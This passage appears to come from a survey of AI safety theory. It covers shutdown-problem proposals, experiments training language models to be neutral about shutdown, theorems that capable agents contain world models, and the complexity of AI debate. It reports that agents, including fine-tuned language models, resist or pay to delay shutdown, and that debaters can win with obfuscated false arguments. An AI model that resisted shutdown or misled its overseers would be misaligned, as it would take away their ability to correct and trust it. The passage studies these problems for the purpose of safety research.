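The obvious combination uses N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press with probability ½. By giving up 1 unit of work, the agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5c, lowering the probability is worth 8.1 + 0.1c, and raising it is worth 0.9 + 0.9c. The agent therefore resists shutdown if c is below 7.75 and seeks it if c is above 10.25. If the agent has to give up less work to change the probability, the safe range shrinks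 towards 10. No fixed c stays safe, because the value of normal work changes. For example, it rises if the agent wins the lottery, which gives the agent more reason to resist shutdown.

### Utility indifference

The LessWrong article *Utility indifference* traces the first technical proposal to a report by Stuart Armstrong, who let the compensation vary. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent gets N if nobody presses and S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is its first action and

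f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a].

The expected utility of a is then E[N | no press; a] whether or not a press occurs, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing one. It still shuts down after a press, because f(a) does not depend on what it does next.

However, an agent that maximises E[N | no press; a] acts as if nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will not spend any time making the machinery stop on command, however severely S penalises the omission. This violates the fourth condition.

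The agent also has a reason to manage the news. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button on tails. If the button then goes unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so building the arm is worth 10. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. If the agent considered what N would have been without the press, the odds would stay even and the arm would gain it nothing. They consider the machinery problem harder, because an agent that behaves exactly like an N-maximiser before the press cannot also spend resources to keep its machines stoppable.

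### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves more general results about agents that need not have a utility function. These agents have preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions). An agent is indifferent between two lotteries if it considers each at least as good as the other, and it has a preferential gap between them if it considers neither at least as good as the other.

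In the First Theorem, the agent can try to prevent a press, leave the button alone, or try to cause a press. These actions change the probability of a press and nothing else. The theorem has six premises:

- **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses this to work out which lottery each present action gives.
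- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** It is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in which of the three actions it took.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Moving probability between parts of a lottery makes no difference to the agent if it is indifferent between those parts.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
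- **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

If such an agent prefers the outcome where the button is not pressed, it reliably tries to prevent the press. If it prefers the opposite, it tries to cause the press. By the third and fourth premises, the agent does not care which action came before the button was pressed or left unpressed. By Backward Induction, it then treats each action as a gamble between the same two outcomes, and by Better Chances, it chooses the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) observes, many agents plausibly think they can do more good while they keep running, which would lead many of them to resist shutdown.

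This theorem does not apply to an agent that lacks a preference between the two results. The Second Theorem shows that an agent can only rarely lack a preference if it satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, which means having no preferential gaps. If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and anything it ranks below X it also ranks below Y. This follows because, without gaps, a lack of preference is indifference, and by Transitivity an agent that is indifferent between X and Y ranks them the same way against every other option.

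Suppose an agent discovers facts and, among trajectories of the same length, prefers those with more facts. Short and long trajectories can each contain 0 to 5 facts, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. The agent can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the pairs. Each of these preferences may give it a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

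The Third Theorem covers manipulation that requires the agent to give up utility. It keeps the Second Theorem's premises and adds Pareto Indifference, the condition that the agent cares only about when the button is pressed and how much utility it gets at each step. Wherever the agent is patient, meaning that it would give up some utility now for enough utility later, it would also give up utility now to prevent or cause a later shutdown.

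For example, a useful fact-finder should prefer 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down straight after finding 50 facts and shutting down one idle step later. It then prefers finding nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 facts at step 1 and shutting down. It would give up all 50 facts to keep running, and a more patient agent would give up more.

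An agent that leaves the button alone in these situations must violate at least one premise, so the theorems sort the possible solutions.

| What the design drops | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent dislikes touching the button | The dislike may be too narrow or too weak |
| Option Set Independence | Utility indifference adjusts the value of shutdown to the options available | Stoppable subsystems and managing the news |
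| Patience | The agent cares little about later steps | The less patient it is, the less useful |
| Completeness | The agent has gaps between trajectories of different lengths | Exploitation, and whether training can produce the gaps |

Thornley doubts the first route because an agent can interfere with a shutdown button in many ways, including misleading arguments, threats and decoy buttons. Training against each known method may teach the agent to avoid only those methods.

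### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) takes the last route. An agent that satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) has preferences between many trajectories that end in shutdown after the same length of time, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. When offered short and long trajectories, a POST agent picks a length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length.

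In the real world, an action usually changes the probabilities of several lengths at once. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule for such cases called Neutrality+. Let X and Y be lotteries that give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, and let u(X | l) be the expected utility of X if shutdown comes after length l. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

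Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summed over the lengths l.

Suppose an agent is writing a report that will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The probability of early shutdown is 65%. The agent could write a script that lowers this to 25%, but the lost time would reduce the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score would rise from 5.10 to 5.50, so an agent that maximised it would write the script. A Neutrality+ agent compares 3 + 9 = 12 with 1 + 7 = 8 and does not write the script.

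The same rule keeps the agent useful because it lets the agent invest early effort in later results. For example, the agent would accept scores of 2 and 12 in place of 3 and 9. It behaves roughly like someone who maximises expected utility but is certain that nothing they do affects when they die. Oddly, it gives late shutdown the same weight whether its probability is 1% or 99%. Designers can set different weights for different lengths by scaling u, but evidence does not change those weights.

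The protection also depends on resistance making the agent's work worse. If disabling the shutdown button improved the work at every trajectory length, perhaps because the button's cable was in the way, a Neutrality+ agent would disable it.

### Can someone exploit the gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences play strictly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than another available one. Suppose an agent has a short trajectory with 5 facts. It can swap this for a long one with 3 facts, then swap that for a short one with 4, and it has no preference about either swap. If it tosses a coin each time, it makes both swaps a quarter of the time and ends up with 4 facts when it could have kept 5.

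In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen rejects the claim and offers theorems about agents that keep the gaps in their preferences without being vulnerable in this way. In the example, an agent that compares whole plans can see that making both swaps is worse than making neither, so it rules out making both and chooses at random between the other two plans.

A related worry, which critics call trammelling, is that an agent may come to act as if its preferences were complete in order to avoid such losses. A commenter on Petersen's post suspects that his proposal just moves all the trammelling to the first step. In the example, an agent that has made the first swap always refuses the second, as it would if it preferred a longer life. The reply to Wentworth and Lorell therefore shows that the agent need not incur these losses, but it doesn't settle how the agent will treat shutdown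 once it has committed to a plan.

### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function for producing POST agents, called DReST. The agent faces the same task several times and cannot observe or remember its earlier choices. In the i-th run, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

The agent's score is c, the best possible score for the trajectory length it chose is m, the number of available lengths is k, and the number of times it has already chosen this length is a. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so repeating a length lowers the reward. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer trajectories.

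With two runs and two lengths, an agent that always gets the best score for its length, and picks the long one with probability p, expects a total of

1 + (p² + (1 − p)²)√λ + 2p(1 − p)/√λ.

Because 1/√λ is larger than √λ, the total is highest at p = ½. For λ = 0.9, the total is about 2.001 at p = ½ and 1.949 for an agent that always picks the same length. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in general, every policy that maximizes expected reward over two or more runs is maximally useful and maximally neutral. Usefulness is the expected fraction of the best score for the chosen length. Neutrality is the entropy of the choice of length, which is 1 for a fair coin toss between two lengths.

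Their first agents learned to navigate a single small grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many grids, where agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. On 200 new grids, agents trained with two algorithms had neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0 for agents trained with ordinary rewards. They also scored higher on usefulness, at 0.74 compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the agents trained with ordinary rewards, possibly because random choices reduce overfitting.

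The team also fine-tuned four language models on 2,048 written tasks in which the model chooses when to shut down and how well to work. They reran these experiments after finding that the order of the options had partly caused some early results. The table gives figures from the October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents*, with ordinary fine-tuning first and DReST second. The last two columns cover choices like the one about the report and the script, where a neutral agent would never make the sacrifice.

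| Model | Neutrality | Pays to delay shutdown | Pays when the gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. Training on choices between fixed lengths carried over to choices between probabilities, as the theory predicts, and added randomness alone would not push Qwen's rate below 50%. But all four models still gave something up to delay shutdown in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test. The models were also choosing between written options, which is weak evidence about how an agent with real control over its servers would behave.

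Thornley concedes that POST alone does not stop an agent from creating subagents if creating them looks good at every trajectory length. He expects exact copies of the agent to be neutral too, and says a POST agent would not give anything up to hide what it was building.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) keeps utility maximisation but makes the agent unsure of its utility estimate. The agent can act, switch itself off, or defer to a human who may switch it off. Suppose acting is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is then worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. An informed human would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if V is the value of acting, deferring to such a human is worth E[max(V, 0)], which is at least as large as both E[V], the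 expected value of acting, and 0, the value of switching off.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, deferring is worth 6 − 10ε, which beats acting only if ε is below 0.4. More generally, if the agent thinks acting is good with probability q, where q is above ½, it defers only if ε < 1 − q, meaning that the human is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. At q = 0.95, an agent would bypass a human who errs one time in ten.

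The agent's confidence may be mistaken. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's finding that an agent with a wrong prior over the human's values or rationality can remain incorrigible in this framework. Soares and colleagues raised a similar problem in 2015. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

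Private information also weakens the incentive to defer. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed that it can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. Suppose a human thinks an action will probably do harm and would shut the agent down if it deferred to her. The agent has seen test results that put the chance of success at 0.9, but cannot show them to her. If success is worth 10 and failure −10, acting has an expected value of 9 − 1 = 8, while deferring is worth 0. An agent that shares her goals would therefore act, even if it had misread the results.

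### Putting safety first

According to *The Oversight Game*, the framework in Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a lexicographic utility and provably satisfies criteria for corrigibility. A lexicographic agent ranks its values and consults a lower one only to break ties in those above it, so no amount of task reward can make up for a loss in a higher value. The framework does not rely on uncertainty about human preferences.

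*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences that it must infer. Each act combines a shutdown instruction with a task option, and preferences over one part must not depend on preferences over the other. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes the paper's condition that the utility gap against evading shutdown "should be infinitely larger" than task utilities. Any finite penalty can fail, because an agent that loses 1,000 units of utility by evading shutdown will still do so to gain 1,001.

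An infinite gap would answer Thornley's worry that an aversion to touching the button might be too weak, but not his worry that it might be too narrow, because someone still has to define or teach what counts as evasion. An infinite gap could also make the agent useless. If staying stoppable outranks everything else, even a tiny increase in the probability of a successful shutdown is worth any amount of work. Soares and colleagues warned of an agent that spends valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

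### What is left to prove

Thornley's theorems are closed statements with short proofs, and formalizing them would require little beyond finite probability distributions and a preference relation. A natural follow-up is to ask, for each of the First Theorem's six premises, whether the theorem still holds without it. This gives six more closed statements. The one for the third premise is easy, because an agent that prefers leaving the button alone to everything else shows that the premise is necessary.

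The proof that POST implies Neutrality+ assumes that the agent satisfies POST exactly, which no trained model does. A useful result would bound how much an agent that satisfies POST only approximately would give up to change its shutdown time. Stating that bound first requires deciding how random the agent's choices between trajectories of different lengths must be. For example, an agent that picks the longer trajectory 99% of the time is choosing at random, but few people would call it neutral.

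The original request for a utility function that meets all five conditions is also a definition problem. Soares and colleagues could not say what an agent should be willing to give up to keep its subsystems stoppable while it "otherwise" maximises N. The counterfactual repair to utility indifference is closer to a formally stated problem, because the claim "this agent never gains by tying the button to bad news" is fully specified in a fixed causal model.

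Accepting shutdown has competing definitions, and a theorem about one may not apply to another. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting if it eventually shuts down, even if it first delays or influences the decision. Carey and Everitt's stricter notion, shutdown instructability, also requires the agent to ensure that a shutdown command comes whenever continuing has negative expected utility.

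Paul Christiano argues that corrigibility is a broad basin of attraction, so an agent that is roughly corrigible would tend to correct its remaining faults. *The Veto Variable* conjectures the opposite tendency and finds no result that settles which view is right. Stating Christiano's claim as a theorem would require a model of how training changes an agent and a measure of how far that agent is from being corrigible.

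## Whether competent behaviour implies a world model or an agent's structure

Thornley defines an agent's preferences by its choices, so his theorems apply to any system whose choices meet their assumptions, whatever goes on inside it. Other researchers have tried to infer what must be inside a system from how well it performs. One question is whether a system that does well across many tasks must contain a model of its environment. Several theorems show that it must, under precisely stated assumptions. Another question is whether such a system must be built like an agent, with beliefs, goals and search as separate parts. Nobody has yet stated this second question precisely enough to prove or refute an answer.

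### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the proof shows much less than the title, which people often cite as if it were the result. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state of the system in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed rule as the model.

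The rule may prescribe the same response to every state. Suppose a device controls a room's brightness with a blackout blind. If it always keeps the blind closed, the room is equally dark in all weather, so the outcome is perfectly predictable. "Always closed" then counts as a model of the weather, although the rule would be the same in any climate. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that such constant policies can be good enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires several coordinated steps. Later theorems therefore require success at many tasks, chosen so that no single response works for all of them.

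### Agents that adapt when the world changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) varies the environment. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on variables in the environment. A causal model of these variables consists of a graph showing which variables directly influence which others, and the probability distribution of each variable given its direct causes. An experimenter can intervene on the variables, for example by forcing one to take a certain value, and can choose between interventions at random. The agent knows which intervention or random mixture the experimenter is using.

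Suppose the agent scores 1 for taking an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. The experimenter makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is r, the total chance is q + (1 − q)r, and an optimal agent starts taking the umbrella when that total passes ½. If the agent switches at q = 1/3, then r = 1/4. Its choices can also reveal causes. An optimal agent takes the umbrella more readily if the experimenter seeds the clouds, but ignores a barometer reading if the experimenter turned the needle by hand.

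Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the optimal decisions under all such mixtures determine the causal model of every variable that influences the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely another one varies but never changes the expected utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its regret when that regret is small, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph. They also prove conversely that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

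The theorem requires the best decision to depend on the environment, so it doesn't apply to the blackout blind. It also requires that the decision not affect the environment. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but most of what a robot does changes its surroundings. A later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), claims in its title that the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when decisions affect the environment.

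### Reading a probability from a bet

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes Kosoy's traps. The agent sees the full state and does not randomise. A goal is a list of conditions to meet in order, or a choice between several such lists. Each condition must be met now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth is the length of its longest list. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

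Suppose we want to know the probability p that a door opens when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Press a green button first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Press a red button first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of these. It can always get back to the door and has no deadline, so its success depends only on how the ten pushes turn out. The table gives the chances for p = 0.3.

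| k | Opens at most k times | Opens more than k times | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

We ask about k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the robot presses green. We call this value of k k*, and estimate p as k*/10. An optimal robot first presses green at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose an alternative that is only half as likely to succeed as the other, so it could first press green at 2, 3 or 4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. The robot never has to push the door, because we need only its first action.

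For N pushes, the error satisfies

|k*/N − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

To see why, let X be the number of times the door opens. The robot chose green at k* and red at k* − 1, so X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* each have probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). If k* lies t standard deviations from the mean of X, Chebyshev's one-sided inequality limits one of these probabilities to at most 1/(1 + t²), so t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). Multiplying t by the standard deviation of X, √(Np(1 − p)), and dividing by N gives the bound. Since N pushes require a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, Richens and colleagues write the bound as √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

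With p = 0.3, N = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.048. Raising δ to 0.9 raises that bound to 0.145, but increasing N to 10,000 lowers it to 0.0145. So an agent that usually fails still reveals an accurate model if it keeps to the same δ on long enough goals. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With 100 pushes, an optimal robot presses green at k = 0 whenever p is below about 0.7%, so a door that opens once in 200 pushes gives the same estimate as one that never opens.

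An agent that is good only at goals about the very next state need not contain a world model. Whatever actions it chooses would also be optimal in a world where every action has the same effect, and in that world a given transition could have any probability.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. With the depth set to 50, the average error still fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. These agents planned with a model they had learned, so the experiment tests whether the procedure can extract a model and gives no evidence that an agent designed without a model would develop one.

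### What "contains" means

In these theorems, an agent contains a world model if its policy determines the transition probabilities to within some error. The policy covers every possible goal, including those nobody gives the agent. In the 2025 theorem, one algorithm calculates the model for every agent that meets the assumptions.

One objection is that recovering a model from behaviour reveals little about the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Each answer from the robot is a single choice between green and red, and the person asking the questions turns the answers into probabilities. A table that listed the right action for every goal and history would contain a model in the same sense, even though no model would be used to choose the actions.

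Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem does not show that an agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. But they reply that a neural network's policy is a function of its internal activations, so any information in the policy must also be in the activations. A highly competent network therefore contains the information that researchers look for when they search it for a world model. These researchers often train a second program, called a probe, to translate activations into states of the world, and it can be unclear whether the model they find belongs to the network or to the probe. The recovery algorithm avoids this problem because no part of it is trained. The reply establishes that the information is present, but the information could still take a form that plays no recognisable role as a model.

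The theorem also implies that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. But the model need not include every causal relation. For example, if each state records both the barometer reading and the weather, the transition probabilities usually don't determine which influences the other at a given moment. Adapting to changes in the environment therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

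### Agents that randomise

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the recovery theorem to agents that choose at random, if δ is below ½. The bound is slightly worse, rising from 0.048 to 0.074 in the example with 100 pushes and δ = 0.1.

The limit of ½ would remain with other goals, although Cifuentes attributes it to his use of goals with two opposed alternatives. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start, then follows the best policy for world A on heads and the best policy for world B on tails. For every goal, it achieves at least half the best possible success rate in both worlds. It therefore meets the condition with δ = ½ in each, and no one can tell from its policy which world it is in.

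He also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. Written as a list of conditions, the goal "at most 3 openings in 10 pushes, or more than 3" has 1,024 alternatives, one for each order of openings and failures. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as one opening or several failures in a row. With p = 0.3, an optimal robot prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one opening (0.3), but prefers one opening to four failures (0.240). These two choices place p between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n in the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

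### Agents that cannot see the whole state

Cifuentes' theorem for random policies still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even nothing. A robot whose sensors always give the same reading can still reveal how often the door opens, because the goals refer to the true state of the world. The robot can wander at random and will eventually have pushed the door ten times without noticing. It needs to know about the door only for its first action, when it bets on green or red. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

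If the goals referred only to observations, this robot's best policy would not depend on the door, and nobody could recover p from the policy. Nayebi studies goals of this kind. Each test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations, and the agent bets on whether its observations will fall in the set. Nayebi assumes only that the agent's regret, the fraction of the best success rate that it loses, is low on average over many tests. An agent that bets the wrong way with probability w has regret 0.89w if the true probability of landing in the set is 0.9, but only 0.18w if it is 0.55. An agent with low average regret must therefore bet correctly on most tests where one outcome is much more likely than the other.

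The agent's memory must then distinguish certain histories. Suppose a robot reaches a door through one of two corridors and sees the same thing at the door either way. The door opens with probability 0.9 after the left corridor and 0.1 after the right. If the robot's memory doesn't record which corridor it took, it must bet the same way on whether the door will open. When both corridors are equally common, it wins half the time instead of the possible 90%, so its average regret, as a fraction of the best win rate, is 0.44.

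Such bets do not reveal exact probabilities, because an optimal agent bets "yes" whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that two different worlds can lead to identical optimal bets on every test. To recover the probabilities, he lets the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent has no regret and is offered ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning, the recovered probabilities have a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

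Assuming low regret only on average weakens the guarantee, even when the agent sees the full state. Nayebi's error bound for that case includes a term at least as large as the average regret, and longer goals do not reduce this term, because the agent may be consistently wrong about a few transitions. Some causal questions would remain open even if we knew the transition probabilities perfectly. For example, we could know that each of two medicines cures half of all patients without knowing whether one would have cured the patients whom the other failed to cure.

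### The agent-structure problem

Nayebi's theorems describe which distinctions an agent's memory must preserve, but not how the agent is organised. His theorem on "informational modularity", in which tests fall into separate blocks, shows that memory must preserve the distinctions each block needs, but a single undivided record of the agent's whole history would also preserve them.

The agent-structure problem is to determine when a system must have separate parts. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth (2022) gave his own version of the problem in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* and offered a bounty for progress. Altair (2024) tries to make the question more concrete in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. For Altair, a system shows agent behaviour if it steers events away from their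 default course and towards a target, and the more specific the target, the more agentic the behaviour. Agent structure would consist of parts such as a world model, a representation of goals and a module that plans. The research group Dovetail, on its page *Agent structure problem*, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

The word "probably" is needed because a lookup table is a counterexample to the same claim about all systems. Over a finite number of steps, a table can in principle represent any policy by listing an action for each sequence of observations. A table copied from a perfect planner acts exactly as the planner does in every environment, but it contains only the listed actions. No condition on behaviour alone can therefore admit the planner and exclude the table.

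Size is an obvious way to tell a lookup table from a planner. With two possible observations at each step, a table for 100 steps needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows, while a program that plans might fit in a few thousand bits. One could therefore restrict the conjecture to systems below a certain size or description length. The limit would have to depend on the length of the task, since a table for ten steps has only 2,046 rows and may be smaller than the planner. A limit on description length alone would also allow a short program that runs a planner in advance, stores its choices in a table and then only looks them up. Excluding it also requires a limit on memory.

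A program can act optimally without separate parts for representing a goal and searching for a plan. In a two-armed bandit whose arms pay with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, where either arm is equally likely to be the better one, an optimal program needs to store only one number, c. It adds 1 to c when the left arm pays or the right arm fails, subtracts 1 when the left arm fails or the right arm pays, and pulls left when c is positive. We could call c a belief, because the odds that the left arm is better are 1.5ᶜ to 1, but no separate part of the program represents a goal or searches for a plan. A theorem that infers such parts from competent behaviour would have to exclude these cases, perhaps by requiring success with so many goals and environments that storing a separate rule for each would take too much space. It would also have to define when two parts of a program are separate.

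Dovetail's *Our research agenda* says that its problems lack "well-defined success criteria" because researchers in agent foundations have not yet agreed on a paradigm. Part of the work is to find definitions that these researchers will accept as capturing the relevant properties of AI systems. Altair's sub-questions include what a planning module could look like, how it relates to search and what exactly a heuristic is. The agent-structure problem is therefore a problem of finding definitions. If someone fixed a programming language, a size limit, a class of environments, a required score and a definition of structure, then "every program within this size limit that reaches this score has this structure" would be a precise statement that is either true or false.

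### A question that is ready for a prover

The recovery theorems already leave some fully specified statements to prove. Cifuentes' result for goals with two alternatives assumes that δ is below ½, but he expects the method to work for larger values. One version of this claim is that for every δ below 1, a deterministic agent's choices fix each transition probability to within C(log n)/n, where n is at least 2 and C depends only on δ.

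This appears to be true, and the missing step is short. Suppose the robot is asked to choose between one opening and one failure. If it chooses the failure, then 1 − p ≥ (1 − δ)p, so p is at most 1/(2 − δ), which is below 1 for every δ below 1. If it chooses the opening, the same bound holds for 1 − p. Cifuentes uses δ < ½ only to get such a bound, and the rest of his argument works with the new one after a change of constants. A Lean file would need to define goals, policies that depend on them, and probabilities over infinite histories.

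Cifuentes also asks which transitions one can recover when goals refer only to observations. The claim that optimal policies for such goals determine a given transition probability in a given environment is a closed statement. His request to characterise all such cases is less definite, because "the transitions that the policies determine" would be a correct but useless answer. A useful answer would give a condition one could check from the environment's transition and observation probabilities.

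## The computational complexity of debate between AI systems

People who rely on a highly capable AI need to know whether its answers are right, including answers too complicated for them to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, who decides which system won and does not have to solve the problem.

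In the formal version of debate, two players argue over a yes-or-no question, Alice for "yes" and Bob for "no". They take turns writing short messages, and then a judge that runs in polynomial time names the winner. Debate decides a set of questions if Alice has a winning strategy whenever the answer is yes and Bob has one whenever the answer is no. With perfect players, debate decides exactly the sets of questions in PSPACE.

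### Why perfect debaters reach PSPACE

Consider this formula, in which each variable is true or false:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y ≠ z).

Alice chooses values for the variables marked ∃ ("there is") and Bob for those marked ∀ ("for all"), in the order they appear. The judge puts the three values into the formula, and Alice wins if it is true. She can always win by making x true and z the opposite of y. In ∃z ∀y: (y ≠ z), she has to choose z before Bob chooses y, so Bob copies her value and wins. The judge checks a single assignment even if the formula has 300 variables and 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments.

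Two arguments show that debate decides all of PSPACE and nothing more.

- **Every PSPACE question has a debate.** A program with S bits of memory has at most 2^S different states, so it must stop within that many steps or loop forever. Alice claims that it stops and answers "yes". She states what its memory contains halfway through, and Bob picks the half he disputes. After S rounds, a single step is left, which the judge checks. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she gives, so Bob can always pick a false one.
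- **Every debate is in PSPACE.** A program can search all possible debates one at a time to find out who has a winning strategy. It only has to remember the current debate.

If Alice argues alone, she chooses all the values herself, and a judge who checks them can decide only NP questions.

Both arguments still work if the players and the judge can consult an oracle, which here represents human judgment. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this is not true of the theorem that a single prover can convince a judge of any PSPACE claim by answering the judge's random questions. That theorem needs a mathematical description of the whole computation, which nobody has for human judgment. Debate can do without this description because it has a second debater.

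### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest Alice may need to know what a program's memory contains after 2^(S−1) steps. If S is 100, no computer could tell her.

An honest debater can lose to a dishonest one even when both have equal computing power. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can show with a fast primality test that she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to know which interval to dispute, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he has one chance in ten of picking the right interval. Alice then divides the interval he picks into ten more, and the process repeats. After about 300 rounds, Bob's chance of having reached the factor is roughly 10⁻³⁰⁰.

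Beth Barnes described such obfuscated arguments in 2020, after they appeared in debate experiments. Alice may not know where the flaw is either.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out every step. Suppose she reviews 500 studies and decides which have serious flaws. Bob checks her work and points to one decision he disputes, and the human judge looks only at that decision.

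If the full procedure takes T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T and can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't depend on T. This version uses cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of the debaters and need not read the whole transcript. Without cross-examination, the midpoint game still needs a constant number of judgments, but the judge's reading time grows with the memory the procedure uses.

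People do not always give the same answer, so the protocol also has a version in which each judgment is random. Its designers checked this version in Lean. Alice states the probability that raters would call a study flawed, and if Bob objects, the judge compares her figure with a sample of ratings. This works if, for some constant K, changing every judgment's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The number of ratings grows with K² and does not depend on T, but even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed point.

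Alice's claim about the 600-digit number fails under these rules because she could never write out a check of every possible factor. But the rules also exclude true claims that an AI can establish only by a method whose argument would be too long to write out.

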